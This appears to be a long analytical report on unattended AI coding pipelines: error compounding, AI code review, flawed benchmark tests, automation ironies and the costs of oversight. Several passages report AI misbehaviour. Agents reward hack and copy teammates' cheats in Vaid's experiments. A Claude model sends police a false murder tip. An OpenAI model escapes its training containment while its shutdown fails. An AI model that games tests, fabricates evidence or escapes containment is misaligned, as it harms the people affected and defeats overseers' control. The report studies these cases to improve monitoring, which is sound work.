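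Wang and colleagues also assessed which safeguards could have helped. Restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would probably have repeated it. They thought that an independent judge who read the neglected evidence could have caught 74% of the faults, but they did not rerun any tasks with such a judge.

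### Why late repairs cost so much

The repair formula assumes that each error is fixed immediately. If an error at step 18 of 100 isn't detected until step 85, the agent has built 67 steps on top of it and may have to redo them all.

Suppose that a job has 500 steps, that the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and that a perfect check runs only at the end. The chance of a clean run is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.66%

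so the agent would need about 152 attempts on average, or 76,000 steps. Now suppose that the check runs after every 10 steps, and that the agent redoes only the block that failed. Each block succeeds 90% of the time, and the whole job takes about 550 steps. The agent and the check are exactly as good as before, but the work falls by more than 99%.

Real checks are imperfect, and teams cannot test many programs properly until several parts are in place. They can still get much of the same benefit by breaking the work into small changes, each with its own tests. This fits Zhao's finding that restarting from a verified result restored accuracy.

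### Can correctness compound?

McCarthy, whose team at StrongDM stopped reading its agents' code, writes that an agent that kept working on a program used to pile up mistakes until the program collapsed. He believes this changed with the second version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5, released in October 2024, when long coding jobs "began to compound correctness rather than error".

A simple model shows what this could mean. Suppose that a program contains D defects, and that each change does three things:

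- It adds a new defects on average.
- It copies or worsens existing ones, adding c × D more.
- It fixes a share r of the existing ones, removing r × D.

If agents fix defects faster than they spread them, so that r is greater than c, the number of defects stops growing when it reaches

D = a ÷ (r − c)

With a = 0.5, c = 3% and r = 5%, a program that starts clean has about 22 defects after 100 changes and levels off at 25. If r is only 2%, it has about 85 defects after 100 changes and about 7,200 after 500, and the number keeps growing. A small difference in the repair rate can therefore determine whether agents can maintain a program indefinitely or will eventually ruin it, although the two programs look much alike at first.

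McCarthy's claim is plausible because a modest improvement in a model could have pushed r above c. But he gives no data for it, and the model he credits was not very reliable on its own. Even its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, finished one-hour tasks only about half the time and reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 15 minutes. The tests that McCarthy's team added would have raised r with any model, so the improvement probably came from both the model and the tests.

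Other teams' experience is consistent with this. Code usually decayed where nobody cleaned it up, as at HumanLayer and in SlopCodeBench, while OpenAI's product team used cleanup agents to keep r above c.

Agents with longer time horizons will make fewer new mistakes, which lowers a, but this only delays the collapse if c stays above r. A team could test whether c is above r by planting a few known defects in a copy of its program, letting the agents make several hundred changes, and counting how many of those defects remain and how many new ones they have caused.

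## Can AI agents inspect the work of other AI agents?

In a pipeline where nobody reads the code, automatic checks and other agents have to catch the mistakes. An unattended machine shop relies on a gauge, which works because it is independent of the lathe and checks each part against a fixed drawing. If the lathe had made the gauge, both could be off by the same tenth of a millimetre, and the gauge would pass shafts with that error.

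### Which software checks work like a gauge?

| Check | Independent of the agent? | What it compares the code with |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and type checks | Yes, unless the agent can switch them off | The rules of the programming language |
| Proof checker | Yes | A formal specification |
| Tests | Only if the agent cannot write or edit them | The right answers for chosen cases |
| Held-out scenarios | Mostly, though an AI model may judge the results | Things a user would do |
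| AI reviewer | Only partly | The request, as the reviewer understands it |

Compilers and proof checkers are the most like a gauge, but they measure very different things. Many compilers check types, the kinds of value each piece of code handles. In the online shop, a type check would catch an address page that looked up an order by date instead of order number. It would not catch the missing ownership check, because code without that check is still valid.

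A proof checker could catch a page that lets anyone change a customer's order. If the formal specification includes the rule that only the customer who placed an order may change it, the page has no valid proof. But if whoever wrote the specification forgot that rule, the proof succeeds and the parcel still goes to a stranger.

Tests and scenarios stay independent only while agents can't alter them. StrongDM hid its scenarios from the coding agents but still relied on an AI model to judge the results. Stanford Law School objects that the AI that writes the code and the AI that checks it may then miss the same things.

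Of the checks in a software pipeline, an AI reviewer is the least like a factory gauge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that a reviewer with no outside specification can only check the code against itself. Such a reviewer can find contradictions, but it can't tell whether the code does what people wanted.

### Two inspectors with the same blind spot

Suppose a program contains 1,000 defects and two inspectors each miss 10% of them. If their misses are independent, the second inspector catches 90 of the 100 defects that the first one missed. The remaining 10, or 1% of the total, become escaped defects, which are faults that pass every check and reach users.

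Now suppose that 50 of the defects are invisible to both inspectors. Each inspector still misses 100 defects, made up of the 50 invisible ones and 50 of the other 950 (about 5.3%). The second inspector therefore misses between two and three of the 50 visible defects that got past the first. About 53 defects escape both inspectors, five times as many as before, although each inspector's overall miss rate is unchanged.

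In general, if each of n inspectors misses a share m of all defects, and a share s is invisible to all of them, then

share escaping = s + (1 − s) × ((m − s) ÷ (1 − s))ⁿ

| Inspectors | Independent misses | 5% of defects invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

A third inspector is almost useless if it has the same blind spot as the first two. A very different kind of check may help much more, even if it is worse on average, because it might catch some of the 50 that the others miss.

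AI reviewers share blind spots. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, one model's five most serious comments included the known bug in about 57% of changes. If three such reviewers missed bugs independently, together they would find 92%. When an agent combined three reviews by that model, the figure rose only to 61%. The agent may have discarded some correct findings, but that is unlikely to explain such a large shortfall.

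Using three models from different companies did no better, at 60%. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both said it worked.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found more benefit from mixing models. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written work, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the other company's model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer. Song also discarded one set of reviews because their origin was uncertain.

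### How many bad changes do AI reviewers catch?

The benchmark in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* has 1,000 changes from open-source projects, each with a bug that people later fixed. In half of them, a human reviewer spotted the bug before the team accepted the change, and in the other half somebody reported it afterward.

Anthropic's Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed in its five most serious comments, or 71.9% overall, for about $3 a change. Opus 4.6 had found 47.7% five months earlier. The gap between the two groups suggests that people and AI tend to miss the same bugs, but finding nearly two-thirds of the bugs that got past human reviewers would still be a great help to most teams.

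Reviewers' scores fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from one company's private code. Fewer than a quarter of the bugs in these changes were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with almost half in the open-source projects. The reviewers also spent only about 8% of their steps running the code, and most of the rest reading and searching.

Other tests give lower scores. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found that the strongest systems caught about a third of known defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist caught 8.1%. The two benchmarks use different bugs and different systems, so a team can't assume either score will apply to its own code.

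These percentages don't measure how often a reviewer objects to good code. A reviewer that rejected everything would catch every bug. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that 35.8% of the problems CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, raised in real projects were false positives. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject correct code, and that more detailed instructions can make this worse.

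In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured both kinds of error. They took 90 changes agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed their original tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Three Claude models then reviewed each change at three levels of effort.

| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected |
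|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low effort | 67% | 6% |
| Opus 5.5, high effort | 45% | 6% |
| Haiku 5.5, low effort | 78% | 6% |
| Haiku 5.5, high effort | 51% | 11% |

About 167 of every 1,000 agent-submitted Django changes that pass the original tests are wrong by the same strict tests. Opus 5.5 at high effort would let about 76 of these bad changes through and reject about 48 good ones. Its reviews would roughly halve the number of bad changes, at 12 cents each. In the repair formula, d would be about 0.55, far below the 0.9 or 0.99 that a long unattended run needs.

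Asking the same reviewer again would not help much. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the high-effort reviews, including 11 of wrong changes, and Opus gave the same verdict every time. If each repeat verdict had been independent of the first, about five of those 11 should have differed.

The reviewers may be better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failed test may have checked for a requirement that was not in the bug report. An AI model made that judgement, but if it is right, some of the reviewers' supposed mistakes were correct decisions.

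### When the standard itself is wrong

An engineering drawing specifies what diameter a shaft should have. Software teams often use tests to specify what code should do, but the tests can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 bug reports from open-source projects, with tests for checking whether a model has fixed each bug. Three experts checked each problem before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024.

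OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least six engineers examined each one, and 59.4% turned out to have serious faults in the tests or the description. The faults were mostly of two kinds:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow. One required a new function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix with any other name failed.
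- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One bug report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the repairs of two others.

For its audit, OpenAI picked problems that were hard for models. A faulty test can make a problem hard, so the rate of faulty problems must be lower in the whole benchmark than in the audit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* earlier estimated the rate at 5–10%. That now looks too low, because the 82 faulty problems in the audit alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500.

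The tests also passed bad work. Shen and colleagues found that stricter tests rejected 18.6% of the 14,446 changes that had passed the original ones. So even tests that experts had checked made both kinds of error, and a typical team's tests get much less scrutiny.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

A change can also pass its tests without being good. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. One task was to send every warning in a program through a new function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the other lines the old way. The output was identical, so a test of the program's behaviour would have passed. But if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another.

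FrontierCode checks for this using tests, limits on which files a change may touch, and AI reviewers that apply the maintainers' written criteria. It also runs the agent's new tests on the old, faulty code, where they must fail. This exposes tests that would pass whether or not the agent had fixed anything. Any team could copy this check, which takes few resources.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced harder tasks and 43% more criteria that a change must meet. Many of these concern thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Opus 5.5 had the highest score at the October launch, 45.5%. A solution that fails any compulsory criterion scores zero, and one that passes them all can still lose marks for style, so Opus must have met all the compulsory criteria at least 45.5% of the time.

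These standards take a long time to create. Experienced developers spent more than 40 hours on each task. At that rate, the 931 changes that the hiring marketplace Twill merged in November would have needed over 37,000 hours for standards alone. A team could spend much less time, since its standards, unlike a benchmark's, don't have to be fair to every possible solution. But every new feature would still need some standard of its own, whereas a machine shop uses one gauge for thousands of shafts.

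### How cheating spreads between agents

Faulty tests can also encourage reward hacking. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether reward hacking spreads. Each programming problem had one faulty test that agents could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report it.

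In most of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. The results below come from several of them:

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. AI reviewers seem much better at spotting clear rule violations than subtle bugs. But rejecting the cheats did not undo their effect, because the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could read it.

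Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat, while most of the OpenAI agents copied the cheat. Other Claude models may not do the same, since Vaid cites another study in which Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

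The experiments exaggerate the danger for a typical pipeline, because honest agents could never pass and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. But OpenAI's audit shows that tests which reject correct code are common enough to worry about. A few of Vaid's results suggest precautions:

- One warning from an honest agent, posted before any cheat had been accepted, cut the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Agents therefore need an easy way to report a broken test.
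- Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% of those that had started with an empty record). When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. Starting each job with a new agent should therefore help.
- Since agents copied even rejected cheats, a team should probably remove them from any record that other agents read.

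### Who checks the whole product?

Agents can also fail as a team without breaking any rules. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It was impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so to meet the safety target the program had to treat at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

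In some runs, one agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent split it into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but only 1 to 5 points for two weaker models. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, so results on one task are a poor guide to how a model's teams will behave on another.

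Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix the problems they found, because those problems were in another agent's part. The worker near Detroit who noticed a wrong part and let the car go was in a similar position. Differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task.

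Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems. It worked better to make one agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, across all five models:

| Arrangement | Extra share of sepsis cases caught |
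|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 points |
| One agent working alone | 24.1 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 points |

The evidence that a safety lead helps is stronger than the evidence for why it helps. An AI model read the records to judge whether agents had tested the program, and it knew each run's final result, which may have influenced its judgement. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the agents were Claude models. But the researchers assigned the safety lead themselves and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model, so the improvement in the sepsis task doesn't depend on the AI model's judgements about testing.

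### Which work can run unattended now?

Checks work best when something outside the pipeline already defines the right answer. Cognition describes a task from another benchmark that asks for a faster version of part of NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. A hidden check tests whether the new version gives the same answers as the original and runs at least 5,000 times as fast. Neither measurement depends on how the agent explains its work, and the same check works for any number of attempts.

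| Work | Best check available | Can it run unattended? |
|---|---|---|
| Converting a program or making it faster | Comparison with the old program | Yes, if the comparison covers what users rely on |
| Code with a formal specification | Proof checker | Yes, if people have checked the specification |
| Small routine changes, such as renaming a function | Compiler and existing tests | Yes, if a bad change is easy to undo |
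| Fixing a reported bug | A test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards | Only where a wrong fix would do little harm |
| New features from a loose description | Scenarios and AI reviewers | Not yet |
| Logins, payments and deleting data | All of these, but one mistake may be permanent | Not without a proof or a person |

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* reaches a similar conclusion, supporting unattended operation only for narrow changes with minor consequences. Bug fixes are the hardest case. Nearly a fifth of the fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests failed stricter ones, even though a good test makes bug fixes look as safe as machining. That failure rate may be tolerable for a misaligned button, which the team can correct the next day.

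The address page controls who may redirect a parcel, so it belongs in the last row even though it looks like a small feature. The shop could move part of it up the table by writing the ownership rule as a test that tries to change a stranger's order, and running it on every page that handles orders. An agent could then safely rebuild those pages overnight as far as that rule is concerned, but someone would have to think of the rule first.

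## Can people supervise a pipeline they no longer work in?

A pipeline still needs people for work such as logins and payments, where one mistake may be permanent. These people have to know the software well enough to recognise a fault and to repair it when the agents can't. Programmers used to learn the software by writing it, but agents now write it for them. Operators of industrial plants had the same problem more than forty years ago, when computers took over the controls.

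### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote that engineers often regard a plant's operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the job, but they can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

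Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After years of watching a computer do the job, the expert may perform like a beginner. People also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

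Operators learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom lessons could replace this. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time.

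Watching an automated process is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments by Norman Mackworth showing that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can alert operators to a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

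The person watching may also be unable to judge the computer's decisions. If engineers installed the computer because it decides better than people do, a person can't reliably tell when it is wrong. Bainbridge called such monitoring "an impossible task".

These problems were partly hidden in the first automated plants, because the operators watching the machines had once done the work by hand. The next generation of operators would not have that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

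### Do the ironies apply to software?

The essay *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents that do office work while a person monitors them. In software, the argument fits emergency repairs better than code review. Bainbridge noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. A reviewer can take the time to understand a proposed change, but a programmer fixing a site that is down is under time pressure, much like a plant operator dealing with a chemical reaction.

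Reviewers do share the operator's problem of looking for rare faults. In the factory that Jiang and Lysenko studied, one person approved 502 changes without asking for a single alteration. At least 25 of the agents' 450 fixes there were wrong, or 5.6%. If the 502 changes were wrong as often, about 28 of them were bad. A reviewer who noticed just one bad change in ten would have had a 94% chance of objecting at least once:

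1 − (1 − 0.056 × 0.1)⁵⁰² ≈ 94%

So this reviewer probably caught fewer than one in ten bad changes, unless they dealt with them another way, such as by closing them. More time for each review would help if the faults were hard to see, but not if the reviewer had stopped looking for them.

People can also strengthen the system. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises specialists in workplace design for treating variation in how people work as a liability, and argues that few of the specialists' own solutions would work without that variation. A reviewer who puts the checklist aside may catch a fault that nobody thought to list, such as the address page's missing ownership check.

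### Comprehension debt

Comprehension debt is the gap between how much code exists and how much of it any person understands. Programmers understand the functions they write, at least for a while, so an ordinary team's understanding grows with its code. When agents write the code and nobody reads it, the gap widens. This causes little trouble until the agents hit a fault they can't fix.

Suppose a programmer can read 400 lines an hour with reasonable care. One person would then need two weeks or a little more to read HumanLayer's abandoned product, which has 30,000 to 40,000 lines. Reading OpenAI's million-line product would take 2,500 hours, or about nine weeks if all seven members of the team did nothing else. The agents would add another 400,000 lines in that time if they kept up their earlier pace.

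Even two weeks of reading might not have saved HumanLayer's program, because reading code doesn't always show why it was written that way. A colleague who wrote a strange function last year may remember the reason, but an agent that starts each job afresh won't have it unless the team kept the plan the agent worked from.

An agent can explain any part of the program on request. This is much faster than reading the whole program and good enough for most questions, so perhaps nobody needs to know the program themselves. But the explanations are least reliable when the team needs them most, because an agent that has misunderstood a fault will probably explain it wrongly too.

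Explanations may also teach less than they seem to. Bainbridge cited memory research suggesting that people remember information better the more they have to think about its meaning. She wondered whether operators would learn less about a plant from displays so clear that they took no effort to read. Programmers who read a neat summary of every change could likewise learn less about the code.

### The queue at the review gate

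A team can avoid comprehension debt by reading everything, but then it has to read as fast as the agents write. Suppose that one person can review ten changes a day, that changes arrive at random, and that some take much longer to review than others. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from submission to approval as

time in days = 1 ÷ (10 − changes arriving per day)

| Changes arriving per day | Average time to approval |
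|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 0.5 days |
| 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 2 days |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit |

If a reviewer can check 10 changes a day, an increase from 5 to 9.5 arriving each day makes the wait ten times as long, even though the reviewer still has a little time to spare. If agents produce 15 a day, the backlog grows by five each day and reaches 100 after four working weeks.

The team can slow the agents down or find more reviewers, but both are expensive. The reviewer can also read faster. A reviewer who checks ten changes in an eight-hour day has 48 minutes for each. Cutting that to half an hour lets them handle 16 a day, which clears the queue. The team will notice that the queue has gone, but not the faults that a slower reading would have caught. PostHog may have ended up with this compromise, since people there skim most of the agents' changes.

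AI can help the reviewer, but checking its help takes time. Bainbridge described a study in which a system performed worse when a computer assisted the operator. The operators were making the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer's answers only added to their workload. A programmer who works out how to solve a problem before judging an agent's solution is in much the same position. That may be the best way to review a difficult change, but it takes up most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

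### How quickly did Anthropic and OpenAI notice?

Two incidents in 2026 tested whether AI companies would notice their models misbehaving. In both, agents were working unattended while logs or monitors recorded what they did, though neither incident happened in a software pipeline.

On 18 July, at about 11:30 p.m., Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one page had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page gave no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

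Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police did not know until the company told them nine days after that, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The police had a record of the tip all along, but their system had marked it as spam. The filter kept investigators from seeing the tip and anyone from learning that an AI model was sending false evidence. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the failure is too large to control.

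A monitor that only checked the model's actions against its instructions might also have missed the tip. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A false murder tip is destructive in the ordinary sense, but to recognise that, a monitor would have to understand how the message could harm an investigation.

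On 20 September, an OpenAI research model escaped its restricted training environment and contacted a chatbot on the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed the shutdown had worked.

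OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a research model produces output. The output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it, and also stops if the system itself goes down, so an operator doesn't have to notice that the stopping system has broken, which was one of the problems Bainbridge raised. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

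An agent that acts every five seconds takes seven more actions in 35 seconds and 1,800 in two and a half hours, so the new system is a large improvement. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop the job. In September, up to 18 minutes passed before a person acknowledged the alert, enough time for about 200 actions. A fast halt would not have helped with the false tip, because for 72 days nobody knew there was anything to stop. OpenAI does not rely on the halt alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* also lists sealed-off environments, safeguards that block actions, and training.

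### Approve, sample or stop?

People can supervise a pipeline by approving every step, sampling the finished work, or letting the pipeline run until an abnormal signal stops it.

| Design | When a person looks | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | Before each action | A few actions that nobody can undo | People start approving without reading |
| Sample finished work | Afterwards | Measuring how common a fault is | Rare faults slip through, and users may meet them first |
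| Stop on an abnormal signal | When an alarm goes off | Work that is cheap to pause | Misses faults that nobody defined as abnormal |

Approving every step demands too much attention, even though it sounds like the safest option. Suppose agents make 50 changes a day and take 200 steps on each. At five seconds per approval, one person would spend almost 14 hours a day clicking. Nearly all of the steps would be harmless, so this is close to the task that people can do well for only half an hour. The reviewer would also learn little from a single harmless step about where an agent is heading.

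Approval works much better for a short list of actions a team can't undo, such as paying money, deleting data or sending a message to a stranger. If Haiku 4.5 had needed permission to submit a form, a person would have seen an invented witness statement before the police received it. That person would have had time to read the requests because there would have been only a handful a day.

Sampling takes less time, and the team can choose how much. If a share f of all changes has a certain fault, the chance that a random sample of n changes includes at least one is

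1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of changes with the fault | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These samples are large enough only if the reviewer recognises the fault on sight. A reviewer who misses half the faults needs a sample about twice as large. A small team can learn a lot about its agents' common mistakes by reading three changes a day for a month, but it can't expect to find a fault that occurs once in a thousand changes.

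To find rare faults, software has to examine everything. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs after its models broke into outside systems during security tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a far larger search. At one minute per transcript, a person would have needed about 4,000 working years to read them all. A random sample of a million would have had only about a 1% chance of including any of the four incidents. Even a complete search can miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody told the software to look for.

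Stopping an agent on an abnormal signal applies Toyota's principle of jidoka. It suits software well because pausing an agent usually loses only a little time. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap, and considered an aircraft in flight a harder case. Some software work is also hard to stop safely. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished, so the team has to prepare a safe stopping point in advance.

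Monitoring software can stop an AI agent before or after it acts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before the model can carry it out, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI describes a monitor that follows an agent's whole run, so it can respond to a series of steps that each look harmless. If the monitor flags a possible attempt to get around a restriction, it can pause the work and prompt the user to review it. The user can let the agent continue if it was a false alarm.

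False alarms can ruin such a system. Suppose that agents take 10,000 actions a day, that one of them is dangerous, and that a monitor wrongly objects to 1% of the rest. It raises about 100 false alarms for every real one. Investigating them at five minutes each takes a full working day, and the person doing it will soon expect every alarm to be false. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% leaves about ten a day, which a person can investigate properly. More data is no substitute for fewer false alarms. At Hamtramck, computers produced more data than workers had time to read.

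A team can combine all three designs by requiring approval for actions it can't undo, letting other work run until an alarm stops it, and checking a sample of finished changes to find out what the alarms miss. It should also trigger the alarm occasionally to check that the agents stop. OpenAI's alarm worked but its shutdown failed, and a drill might have revealed the fault before September.

### Should people plan instead of read?

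Many teams want to move people upstream to work on plans and architecture, which is how a program is divided into parts and how those parts work together. A plan is quicker to read than the code it produces. Planning also avoids the vigilance problem, because the planner makes decisions instead of waiting for a rare mistake. A bad decision is also much easier to correct before agents have built on it.

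The objection is that people who never read code will plan badly. Suppose the planner of the online shop believes a central part of the program checks who owns each order, when every page has to do its own check. The plan for the address page will then leave the check out, and reviewers who share the belief will see nothing wrong. Bainbridge thought that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and a planner who never sees the code gets feedback only when something breaks.

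HumanLayer's experience supports the objection, because the team had to give up its program even though Horthy had for a time read the agents' plans. OpenAI's product team is the best counterexample, because its engineers designed the layers and rules of a million-line program without reviewing most of its code.

But those engineers had presumably learned to program by hand, so, like the first people who watched automated plants, they could draw on skills from their old jobs. Their success is good evidence that experienced programmers can plan for agents for several months, but weak evidence about how they would do after five years, or how newcomers who have never maintained a program themselves would do.

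Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. A software team could similarly have each engineer make one change a week without an agent, in a different part of the program each time. If that took half a day, it would take up 10% of the engineer's working week. Time spent reading a random sample of the agents' changes would also count as practice.

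Engineers need separate training for emergencies, because routine changes don't teach them to find a fault under pressure. Bainbridge recommended simulators for rare events, but warned that nobody can simulate a fault they don't know about, so the training should teach general ways of investigating. A software team has an advantage over a power station because it can copy the whole program cheaply. Every few months, the team could break the copy, turn the agents off and time how long its engineers take to find the cause. If equally difficult faults take longer to find each year, the team is losing the ability to step in.

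## When does it pay to remove the last person?

Reviewing changes takes up time that a company pays for, and so does keeping engineers in practice. Whether a review is worth its cost depends on four quantities:

- r, the cost of the review
- q, the chance that the change is faulty
- c, the share of faults that the reviewer catches
- L, the average loss when a faulty change reaches users

On average a review prevents a loss of q × c × L, so it pays when

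r < q × c × L

Suppose that half an hour of a programmer's time costs $50, that 2% of changes are faulty, and that the reviewer catches 60% of the faults. The review breaks even at a loss of

L = 50 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6) ≈ $4,200

A misaligned button would cost the online shop much less than that, and a leak of customers' card details far more. The table shows how the break-even point moves. The 55% in the third row is roughly the share Opus 5.5 caught when it reviewed agents' changes to Django.

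| Situation | Faulty changes | Share caught | Cost | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 2% | 60% | $50 | $4,200 |
| Agents make a tenth as many faults | 0.2% | 60% | $50 | $42,000 |
| An AI reviewer has already removed 55% of the faults | 0.9% | 60% | $50 | $9,300 |
| The same, but the person tends to miss what the AI missed | 0.9% | 30% | $50 | $18,500 |
| An inattentive reviewer | 2% | 10% | $50 | $25,000 |
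| A quick skim | 2% | 10% | $10 | $5,000 |

A skim breaks even at almost the same loss as a careful review, but it saves much less when faults are expensive. If a fault would cost $100,000, a careful review is worth $1,200 and a skim is worth $200.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their hours on it, and as AI reviewers improve, they leave fewer faults for people to find. The table supports the direction of this argument but not such a general conclusion. As long as agents make some faults and people catch some of them, review is worthwhile when a missed fault would cause a large enough loss.

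### A few changes carry most of the risk

Suppose that 50 of the shop's next 1,000 changes affect payments, where a fault costs $200,000, and that a fault anywhere else costs $500.

| | 950 ordinary changes | 50 payment changes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected faults, at 2% | 19 | 1 |
| Cost of reviewing them all | $47,500 | $2,500 |
| Loss prevented | $5,700 | $120,000 |
| Loss prevented if only 0.2% are faulty | $570 | $12,000 |

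Reviewing everything costs $50,000 and prevents almost $126,000 in losses. Nearly all of that benefit comes from reviewing the payment changes, so the shop would do better to review only those. Even if agents became ten times as reliable, reviewing payment changes would still prevent losses of almost five times its cost.

The shop may not know in advance which changes are dangerous, since the address page looked like a small feature. It can also draw the wrong conclusion from its own records. There is a 36% chance that none of the 50 payment changes is faulty, and the shop would then conclude that a typical fault costs $500 and that it should stop reviewing altogether.

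### How many clean reviews does it take to trust an agent?

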